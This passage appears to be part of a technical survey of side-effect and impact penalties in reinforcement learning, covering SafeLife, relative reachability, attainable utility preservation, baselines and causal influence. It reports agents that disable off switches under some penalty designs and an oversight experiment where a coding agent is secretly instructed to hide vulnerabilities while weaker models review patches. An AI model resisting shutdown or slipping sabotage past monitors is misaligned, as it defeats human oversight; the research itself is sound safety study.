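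Another reason is that computing the score takes a full simulation of the world without the agent, followed by 1,000 further steps of both worlds. This is feasible once per episode but not at every step, and a robot in a real office couldn't do it at all.

### Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tried to separate learning to be careful from learning the task. They train two agents. The safe agent learns only from a penalty for side effects at each step and gets no reward for the task. The task agent learns from the task reward, but its training objective also includes

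$$\beta\, D\big(\pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot|s),\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot|s)\big),$$

a weight times the distance between the two agents' action probabilities. The safe agent therefore acts as a trusted-policy baseline that training has produced, so no person has to write it.

They tried two options for the distance $D$. The first was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, so it stays finite even if one agent takes an action that the other never would. The second was a Wasserstein distance between summaries of the agents' behaviour. Both compare the agents' choices of action rather than the effects of those actions, so a harmless detour can produce a large distance.

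Miret and colleagues also tested whether carefulness transfers between tasks. They took a safe agent trained on pruning without spawners and used it, with no further training, to guide an agent that had to build patterns on a changing board. They also used a safe agent trained to build on static boards to guide one that had to prune on changing boards. On building, the guided agents performed roughly as well as those trained with the ordinary penalty. On pruning, the guided agents learned the task, while those trained with the ordinary penalty caused few side effects but never learned it.

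This may work because the agent causes every change on a static board, so the safe agent never learns to fight spawners. But that wouldn't explain why safe agents trained on changing boards also did well. The comparison also depends heavily on the settings. Miret and colleagues picked a single penalty for the baseline and reported the runs they judged to best combine performance with safety. The results show the method can work, but a better-tuned baseline penalty might have closed some of the gap.

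### SafeLife since 2020

In October 2020, Wainwright (2020), in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, opened a public competition. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* benchmark page gives the formula for the ranking:

$$75\times\text{reward}+25\left(1-\frac{\text{steps}}{1000}\right)-200\times\text{side effects}.$$

The reward and the side effects are both fractions. A perfect agent scores close to 100, and one that does nothing scores zero. If only green cells are counted, the unpenalised agents in the table would score about 23 on pruning with spawners and −15 on building with spawners. People with some practice score in the low to mid 90s. Because of sampling noise, even a perfect agent on a spawner level may show side effects of up to 0.03, which would lower its score by 6 points.

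Weights & Biases, which hosted the competition, published some first runs with 6 million training steps. Many agents finished with negative scores, and navigation again caused the most side effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests another penalty in SafeLife, attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same work.

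Burden and colleagues asked whether training an agent for longer makes it safer. They used PPO and an older method, deep Q-networks (DQN), to train agents to build patterns on static boards, and then ran each for 13,000 episodes. None of the agents had a side-effect penalty.

| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.25 |
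| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 68% | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.24 |
| Random actions | – | 10% | 0.69 |

The PPO agents got safer between 5 and 10 million steps, but tripling the training after that made no difference. This resembles the early drop in side effects and the plateau that Wainwright and Eckersley saw. The agent that was safest on average passed 4% of levels, nearly the lowest rate of any agent.

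PPO agents caused little damage in episodes where they earned either almost no reward or all of it, and the most damage when they earned an intermediate amount. The averages don't show this pattern. Burden and colleagues suspect that the agent only partly knew what to do in the intermediate episodes, and suggest that an agent could act more cautiously when it is unsure, but they didn't test this.

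Partnership on AI seems to have stopped working on SafeLife. The software now supports levels with several agents but has no benchmark levels of that kind. Partnership on AI's website lists only two posts about SafeLife, and the later one is the leaderboard announcement from October 2020.

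## Relative reachability and attainable utility: penalising lost options

A robot can usually put back a vase it has moved, but it can't undo breaking one. Total variation and KL divergence ignore this difference, and the earth mover's distance reflects it only if the designer builds it in. The main alternative to comparing distributions over states is to compare what the agent could still do afterwards. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach other states. Attainable utility preservation measures how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

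### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state that is certainly one step away has reachability $\gamma_r$, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. If $\gamma_r=1$, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there.

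The simplest penalty is unreachability, $1-R(s;s')$, where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the baseline. This penalty hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases scores the same as breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

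In the vase room, suppose the cat has left and the robot can move the intact vase, put it back, or break it in either position, each in one step. With $\gamma_r=0.9$, the reachabilities of "intact", "moved" and "broken" are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 from the intact state. Once the vase has broken, they are 0, 0 and 1. The penalty for breaking it is therefore $(1+0.9+0)/3=0.63$. Moving the vase lowers only the reachability of "intact", from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is $0.1/3=0.03$. Without discounting, the penalty is 0.67 for breaking the vase and 0 for moving it.

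Relative reachability only partly fixes the problem of the hundred vases, however. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases and four states, in which breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable. In general, breaking $k$ vases makes a fraction $1-2^{-k}$ of the states unreachable, however many vases there are. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two, and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. An agent that has already broken ten vases would add less than 0.0005 to its penalty by breaking an eleventh. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, which could help, but somebody would have to choose or learn the weights.

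### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replaces reachable states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible. The agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

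where $\varnothing$ is the no-op and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. (An earlier version also divides the penalty by the total value available after a no-op, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.) The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one, which the designer may have failed to write down.

Random goals are enough to distinguish the moved vase from the broken one. Give the intact, moved and broken states rewards $a$, $b$ and $c$, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and set $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that starts in the intact state collects $a$, then goes to the best state and stays there, for a value of $a+9\max(a,b,c)$. If it starts in the moved state, the value is $b+9\max(a,b,c)$. If it starts in the broken state, the value is $10c$, because it can't leave.

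| Deviation from "intact" | Moved | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, $\gamma_r=0.9$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, $\gamma_r=0.9$ | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Relative reachability, no discounting | 0 | 0.67 |
| Attainable utility, average over random goals | 0.33 | 2.51 |

The rows use different units, so only the ratios are worth comparing. Attainable utility penalises breaking the vase about 7.5 times as much as moving it, although nobody specified that vases matter.

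Attainable utility also takes less computation. Exact relative reachability requires a reachability value for every pair of states, which is infeasible in environments much larger than a toy grid, while attainable utility requires only one value function per auxiliary goal. If each vase has its own auxiliary goal, which rewards the agent while that vase is whole, every broken vase adds the same amount to the penalty.

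Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well. Turner penalises gains in ability to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can pursue nearly every goal better than in the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

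Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show what behaviour each baseline encourages. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal square just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. The starting-state baseline counts the eaten sushi as a loss, because the agent can no longer reach a state where the sushi exists. This gives the agent a reason to knock the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

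In the other, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase is a deviation that incurs a penalty at every later step. The agent can collect its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt, which returns the world to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

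The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives one penalty for the change and gains nothing further by undoing it. But a plain comparison with the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, it would have broken under a no-op as well, so the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage.

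The remedy is to compare futures. From both the current state and the baseline state, a model simulates a series of no-ops, called an inaction rollout. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value $V_x$ in the penalty with its average along the rollout,

$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x\big(s^{(k)}\big),$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops. If the vase breaks after $k$ steps and the agent loses no options before then, the penalty is $\gamma^k$ times what it would be for breaking the vase at once. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a delay of two steps, that is 81%.

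Rollouts matter for the off switch too. Turner gives the example of an agent that will be off unless it disables the switch within two steps. With $\gamma=0.996$, being off lowers the attainable value for the goal of staying on by 250 points. Comparing one step ahead gives a difference of only 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. After a longer series of no-ops, the agent is on if it disabled the switch and off if it didn't, so the penalty is large.

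### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on these two worlds and on two others. In the box world, the shortest path to the goal permanently pushes a box into a corner, and a slightly longer path leaves the box recoverable. In the off-switch world, the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches the goal. The table lists the worlds where each combination failed. "Losses" means the penalty counts only decreases, and "changes" means it counts increases too.

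| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses | Sushi | Vase, off switch | None |
| Relative reachability, discounted, changes | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses | Sushi | Off switch | None |
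| Relative reachability, undiscounted, changes | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses | Sushi | Vase (sometimes), off switch | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted, changes | Sushi | Vase | None |

The stepwise column leaves out the off-switch world, where their rollout method doesn't work.

For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. If a combination failed, then none of the eight weights worked well. Success is weaker evidence, because choosing the weight this way requires the hidden measure, and a designer who could compute that would have little need for an impact penalty.

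Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and has no influence. Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting when it counts only losses, because taking a vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty, which leaves nothing to offset. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so these two worlds mostly test whether a penalty does harm.

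Turner ran similar tests on five small worlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. The version with the stepwise baseline, penalties on all changes and nine-step rollouts passed all five. Changing any one of these choices made the agent fail at least one test. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person and disabled the off switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. It also disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and when there were no rollouts. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate in one of these worlds.

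### One random goal in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, which has billions of states, compared with dozens in the grid worlds. Goals that assign an independent random reward to each state would be very hard to learn there. Instead, they collected observations from an agent moving at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to reduce each observation to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue it and 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty.

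The table compares the result with ordinary PPO, which had no side-effect penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Green side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build, static board, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build, static board, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells, static board | About equal | About 75% |
| Build, board with spawners | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that wasn't designed with green cells in mind. The spawner result is the most impressive, because penalties based on the starting state had failed badly there. The score covers only green cells, though, so it doesn't measure what happened to the yellow ones. The researchers also tested the agents on their training levels, usually eight at a time. When every episode used a new level, reward fell with the one-number encoding, but a 16-number encoding kept reward up while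 reducing side effects.

Nobody knows exactly why one goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different goals rise and fall together, so destroying a pattern is bad for almost any of them. That wouldn't explain why four or eight goals did worse than one. They also suspect the penalty happened to help the agent learn the task, since the agent sometimes earned more reward than PPO. A different random goal, made without the autoencoder, had little effect on static boards but removed 48% of the side effects on boards with spawners.

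The method does have a clear theoretical reason to leave reversible actions alone. If the agent can certainly get from each of two states to the other within $k$ steps, the best achievable value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, that limit is 1 for a change the agent can reverse in one step and 8.8 for a change that takes ten steps to reverse. The highest possible value is 33.

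### How lost options relate to total variation

Lost options and shifted distributions look like separate ideas, but the penalty on attainable utility is itself a distance between two transition distributions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* defines the attainable-utility distance as

$$d_{AU}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_R\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]\Big|,$$

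where the outer average runs over random reward functions $R$ and $V^*_R$ is the best achievable value. Take $P$ as the distribution after the agent's action and $Q$ as the one after a no-op. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, the penalty is an estimate of $\lambda\gamma\,d_{AU}(P,Q)$ from a sample of goals. The sample can be fairly small. If one rescales the distance to run from 0 to 1, 185 random goals estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% probability, however many states there are.

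This distance ranks the two routes past the vase correctly. With the random goals used above, and no cat after the first step, route B is at a distance of 0.20 from the no-op and route A at no more than 0.09. The earth mover's distance gave the same order, but only after somebody had decided how bad it is to move a vase, whereas here the order comes from what the robot can and can't undo.

Turner proves that total variation limits this distance. Let $f^\pi_P$ be the expected discounted number of visits to each state when the agent starts from a state drawn from $P$ and follows policy $\pi$. This is the occupancy measure over states without the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1,

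$$d_{AU}(P,Q)\le\max_\pi\,\mathrm{TV}\big(f^\pi_P,f^\pi_Q\big),$$

where TV is half the sum of the absolute gaps and can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

For the proof, fix one reward function $R$. Some policy is the best one for $R$ from every starting state, so the same policy gives the best achievable value under both $P$ and $Q$. The difference between the two values is then

$$\sum_x\big(f^\pi_P(x)-f^\pi_Q(x)\big)R(x).$$

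Both sets of visits have the same total, so the positive gaps add up to the total variation and the negative gaps add up to minus the total variation. The sum is largest when $R$ is 1 wherever the gap is positive and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the total variation. It can't be lower than minus the total variation. The largest total variation over all policies is therefore a limit on the size of the sum for every $R$, so it also holds for the average.

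The same argument gives a cruder but more easily computed limit. If two transition distributions have total variation distance $\delta$, one can couple the starting states so that they differ with probability $\delta$, and the visits then differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the vase room, $\delta$ is 0.08 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so neither route can be more than 0.8 from the no-op in attainable utility. The true distance is 0.20 for one route and at most 0.09 for the other.

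The converse is false, as the moved vase shows. A room where the vase is certainly intact and one where it is certainly moved differ in attainable utility by 0.33 on average, because the robot can turn either room into the other in one step. But if the robot's policy is to stand still, it spends all ten of its discounted visits in "intact" in one room and all ten in "moved" in the other, so the total variation is 10, the largest possible. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total variation would be 100, while the average difference in attainable utility would still be 0.33.

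Limiting how far the visited states can shift under any policy therefore protects the agent's options, but the world can still end up far from the baseline. For example, an agent with a light penalty on lost options could move every chair in an office, since each move is easily reversed.

### Distance-impact penalties

A distance-impact penalty penalises the agent for the distance between the actual world and the baseline, regardless of what the agent could still do. A simple example is the penalty per changed cell in SafeLife, which uses the starting state as its baseline. Turner and colleagues compared it with their own method. On static boards, it protected green cells better in two of the three tasks and about equally well in the third, but the agent earned less reward, probably because the penalty is the same for moving a crate out of the way as for wedging it in a corner forever. On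 boards with spawners, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a version that could handle spawners. Let $p(s_t|A)$ be the probability of state $s_t$ given the agent's actions, averaged over every disturbance the agent did not cause, and let $p(s_t|B)$ be the same for the baseline's actions. The penalty would be a divergence between these two distributions. Averaging before comparing removes most of the differences due to chance, as in SafeLife's score. In 2021, they knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

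Turner's bound suggests that a penalty on total variation is stricter than a penalty on lost options, since keeping total variation small also keeps the loss of options small. The total variation penalty would also cover changes that don't affect the agent's own options, provided the state records them. But it penalises harmless, reversible changes as heavily as permanent ones.

### Which goals should count?

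The most obvious objection to attainable utility is that the designer has to pick the auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI could choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight stops production and a low one allows the toxic waste. Auxiliary value functions could distinguish the two kinds of waste, but then the designer has to specify what is valuable, which the method was supposed to avoid.

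The experiments with random goals are a partial reply, because nobody chose those goals to match the side effects, but they were run in small worlds where the agent can reach and use nearly everything. Koen Holtman commented on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a blog post by Krakovna, who posts as Vika. He asked how an agent with such a penalty would choose between driving over a human, some pigeons or some cats. Krakovna thought that hitting a pedestrian would remove more options than scaring a pigeon, but agreed that the agent would probably need some knowledge of what things mean, which it might learn by observing how people arrange the world.

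Turner conceded more, writing that the choice between pigeons and cats depends on values, and that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's attainable utility. He mainly wanted to stop a very capable AI from gaining power, which he thought might not require knowledge of values. I think he was right to separate these problems, because an agent's own options are a plausible measure of its power but a poor guide to its effects on things other people value.

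Another objection is that these penalties apply to good effects too. Lindner and colleagues say an impact penalty would discourage the AI at the chemical plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so. Penalising only losses would reduce this problem, but in the gridworlds, agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch under the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising gains can hinder useful change. So far, no version avoids both problems without some notion of which gains people want.

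### Delayed effects and the open door

The rollouts that catch delayed effects also create a problem. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the door stays open in a future of no-ops. Once the door is open, the new baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not cancel the earlier penalty.

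The agent should offset, or undo, an effect that was only a means to the task, such as an open door, but not one that was the point of the task, such as a rescued vase. The inaction baseline encourages offsetting in both cases, and the stepwise baseline encourages it in neither.

Vika proposes going back to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent earns reward for as long as the vase is safe, rather than once for saving it, putting the vase back on the belt loses more reward than it avoids in penalties. Where rewards are rare, the baseline could instead restart from the current state each time the agent earns one, so that finished work becomes part of the baseline.

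Lindner and colleagues find three faults with the continuing reward. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm in the rewarded states. Some tasks have no moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They prefer to use a causal model to find out which states follow from the goal, and to prohibit only the undoing of those states. This works in theory for tasks with a definite goal state, but they do not resolve the problem for other tasks.

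They also object to filling the rollouts with no-ops. An agent that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare to land, so the penalty for a safe jump is the same as for a fall. Simulating the agent's own policy instead would fix this, but would need a more complete model. Krakovna and colleagues point out that where a no-op would crash a car, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the car is wrecked in the baseline anyway. Turner suggested in the comments training a simple, unambitious policy to replace the no-op, which would make it a trusted-policy baseline.

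### What problem is the penalty solving?

These choices would be easier to settle if the penalty were the solution to a well-defined problem. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) propose one in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The agent sees the whole environment but knows only a probability distribution over reward functions, not which one is true. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent has to act without knowing something relevant. At some point the designer reveals the true reward function, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. The problem is to decide how the agent should act until then.

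If the designer reveals the truth with a fixed probability $p$ at each step, the agent should act as if its reward were

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big],$$

with the discount factor reduced to $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions. The second term is the average value the agent could achieve from state $s$ once it knows its goal. Preserving options is therefore no longer an extra rule. It follows from maximising expected reward when the goal will become clear later.

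One can rewrite this to look much like an impact penalty:

$$\bar R(s_t)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s_t^{\varnothing})-V^*_R(s_t)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s_t^{\varnothing})$ is averaged over the states that a baseline policy would have reached by step $t$. With the random goals from the vase room, the average best value is 7.25 from either "intact" or "moved" and 5 from "broken". If $p$ is 0.1, the weight is 1/9, and a broken vase costs the agent 0.25 at every step, while a moved one costs nothing.

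But the likeness is only partial. The baseline term doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so every baseline policy leads to the same behaviour, and the long argument about baselines doesn't arise here. There is also no absolute value, so the agent gains by acquiring more options than the baseline has. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it. The formal problem doesn't capture this danger, because it assumes that the correction arrives on schedule whatever the agent does. They call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science", and they do not derive any existing method as a solution.

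They also scored agents by the problem's own standard, with the true goal arriving at step 10. In the crate world, an agent with the attainable-utility penalty beat an ordinary agent on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world where the side effect was bumping into a person, it won on only 493, no better than chance, and they don't know why. When the true goal counted the side effect, the penalised agent won easily in both worlds. It also lost very little when the goal was the exact opposite.

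### Setting the weight from observed harm

The weight $\lambda$ has been a loose end throughout. Turner advises starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is the procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein feared could skip the safe range. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight move during deployment instead. They keep the shape of the attainable-utility penalty but replace the value functions with scores $q_i(s,a)$ from any set of reviewers, such as smaller language models. At each step the agent picks the action that maximises

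$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where $U$ is the agent's own score for the action and $a_0$ is a cautious default. The system then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept and $\eta$ is a step size. Harm raises the weight and good behaviour lowers it.

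This rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose the default is always harmless and the reviewers always score other actions at least slightly differently from it. In a finite environment, there is then some weight $\bar\lambda$ above which the agent always picks the default. The weight can't climb more than one step past $\bar\lambda$, because the losses stop there. Adding up all the updates shows that the total loss in excess of the target equals the total rise in the weight divided by $\eta$. After steps 0 to $t$, the average loss is therefore at most

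$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}.$$

The proof needs no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, an agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with small, medium and large effort budgets. Half the time, on average, the agent had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch in ten calls after being shown four random files from the project. The least thorough patch was the default.

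| Accepted rate of harm | Harmful patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stays close to the target or below it, as the theory predicts, so the calibration clearly works. But in this test the penalty seems to have contained little information about which patches were dangerous. Ignoring the reviewers and choosing at random for each issue, with a 9% chance of deploying the most thorough patch and the default otherwise, would be expected to give 5% harmful patches and solve 13.5% of issues. With the reviewers, 14.3% were solved, a difference of two or three issues out of 300. At a target of 25%, the reviewers' advantage over random choice with the same rate of harm is a little over one percentage point.

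In a text adventure game with labels for unethical actions, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, it was 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% respectively. Each run lasted 100 steps, with a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of zero. At the 5% target, the weight typically peaked at about 0.8, which allows an excess of up to eight percentage points. Missing that target by 1.2 points is therefore unsurprising.

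The rule also depends on harm being detected. In the software test, it received feedback after every deployment on whether the patch had been malicious, which is rarely possible in practice. Overman and Bayati show that noisy or delayed feedback weakens the guarantee only gradually, but they say the method suits frequent, moderate harms better than very rare catastrophes.

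## Causal action influence: detecting what a robot can affect

The designer of a small gridworld knows the transition probabilities and can calculate penalties exactly, but for a physical robot arm, someone must first estimate from data how its actions change the objects around it. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) trained a neural network to predict these changes. They used its predictions to calculate causal action influence, which measures how much the choice of action matters to one object in one state. They wanted to speed up learning, not to limit side effects. An untrained arm spends most of its time where it can't touch anything, so it helps to identify the moments when it can.

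### Definition and a two-action example

Seitzer and colleagues divide the state into parts, one for each object. The influence on object $j$ in state $s$ is

$$C^j(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S'_j|s,a)\,\|\,P(S'_j|s)\big)\Big].$$

$P(S'_j|s,a)$ is the distribution of the object's next state after action $a$, and $P(S'_j|s)$ is the average of these distributions over all actions. The policy $\pi$ picks actions uniformly at random, so the baseline is a robot that acts at random rather than one that does nothing. If every action leads to the same distribution, the influence is zero, however much the object moves by itself.

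This quantity equals the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next state, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that next state. By definition, the mutual information is

$$I(S'_j;A\,|\,s)=\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a)P(s'|s,a)\log\frac{\pi(a)P(s'|s,a)}{\pi(a)P(s'|s)}.$$

The two factors of $\pi(a)$ in the fraction cancel. For each action, the sum over $s'$ is then the KL divergence in the first formula, and the remaining $\pi(a)$ averages these divergences over actions.

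If the robot in the vase room stands still half the time and takes route B the other half, the average distribution is (0.94, 0, 0.06). The KL divergence from this average is 0.019 nats for the no-op and 0.012 for route B, so the influence, which is the average of the two, is 0.015 nats. Entropy, which measures uncertainty, gives the same answer. The entropy of the vase's outcome is 0.227 nats when the action is unknown, 0.098 after a no-op and 0.325 after route B. Knowing the action therefore lowers the entropy to 0.212 nats on average, a drop of 0.015.

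Comparing with an average also prevents infinite scores. With $K$ equally likely actions, the average gives each outcome at least $1/K$ of the probability that any single action gives it, so no action's divergence from the average can exceed $\log K$.

Seitzer and colleagues prove that whether the influence is zero doesn't depend on the policy, as long as the policy gives every action some probability. The size of the influence can still vary a lot between such policies. If one action in a thousand is certain to break a vase and the rest never do, the influence is 0.008 nats under the uniform policy and 0.69 nats under a policy that takes the dangerous action half the time.

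### Estimating influence with a learned model

The network takes a state and an action and predicts a normal distribution for the object's next position, with a mean and a variance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. To estimate the influence in a state, the program samples $K$ random actions, predicts the result of each, and uses the average of the predictions in place of $P(S'_j|s)$:

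$$\hat C^j(s)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(s'_j|s,a^{(i)})\,\Big\|\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(s'_j|s,a^{(k)})\Big).$$

The KL divergence between a normal distribution and a mixture of several has no exact formula. Seitzer and colleagues average a lower and an upper bound and set negative results to zero. When all actions have the same effect, the true divergence is zero, but the average is about −0.077 nats per coordinate, or −0.23 for a position in three dimensions. Setting negative results to zero corrects this error, but it can also make a weak influence register as none.

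Sampling is a bigger problem when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a program that samples 64 actions at random will miss the danger about 94% of the time. Seitzer and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference overall, but they expected it to matter in edge cases.

The same network can compare an action directly with a no-op, which takes only two predictions. In one dimension, if both predictions have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are $\Delta$ apart, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 cm, pushing a cube 1 cm scores 2 nats and pushing it 2 cm scores 8. So KL between these predictions grows with distance, unlike KL over the categories "intact", "moved" and "broken". But the score also depends on the network's predicted uncertainty. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.1 cm, the same 1 cm push scores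 50 nats.

### Where the estimate can fail

The normal distribution is a reasonable choice for small movements of a cube, but a poor one for a vase that either falls or doesn't. If a cube has an even chance of staying put or sliding 10 cm, the best single normal distribution is centred at 5 cm, where the cube never ends up.

The network also needs data on the actions whose effects it must predict. Random actions would cover them evenly, but a randomly moving arm rarely touches anything. Seitzer and colleagues got better predictions by training on everything the arm did, even though this can bias the estimate.

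Another assumption is that the state includes everything relevant. If something hidden affects both the choice of action and the result, the network can attribute its effect to the action. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (Baldo, Castri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its simulated robot can flash a light to ask people in a corridor to make way. The robot got through in 63% of the runs where it signalled and 84% of those where it didn't, so signalling appeared to lower the success rate by 21 percentage points. But the robot signalled more often when suitcases, which can't move aside, blocked the corridor. When Baldo and colleagues compared runs with the same kind of corridor, signalling appeared to raise the success rate by 6 points.

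The example shows how hidden causes can reverse an estimate, but it is weak evidence that the light works. Most of the gain comes from runs with suitcases, where the robot succeeded in 5 of 19 attempts with the light and 1 of 10 without. If the light had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 30% of the time.

Choosing actions at random while collecting data breaks the link between hidden causes and actions. Another option is to infer the hidden variables. *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (Han, Basu and colleagues, 2024) does this from recordings, using observations from before and after each moment. This recovered the causal links better than using the past alone. However, a robot choosing its next action doesn't have the later observations.

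Someone also has to tell the program what the objects are. *Do-JEPA* (2026) examines whether a learned model can identify the object an action affects directly. In simple synthetic systems, comparing outcomes with and without the action identified that object, but training the model to use few connections did not. When observations were further apart in time, the model could identify only which objects the action eventually affected, directly or indirectly.

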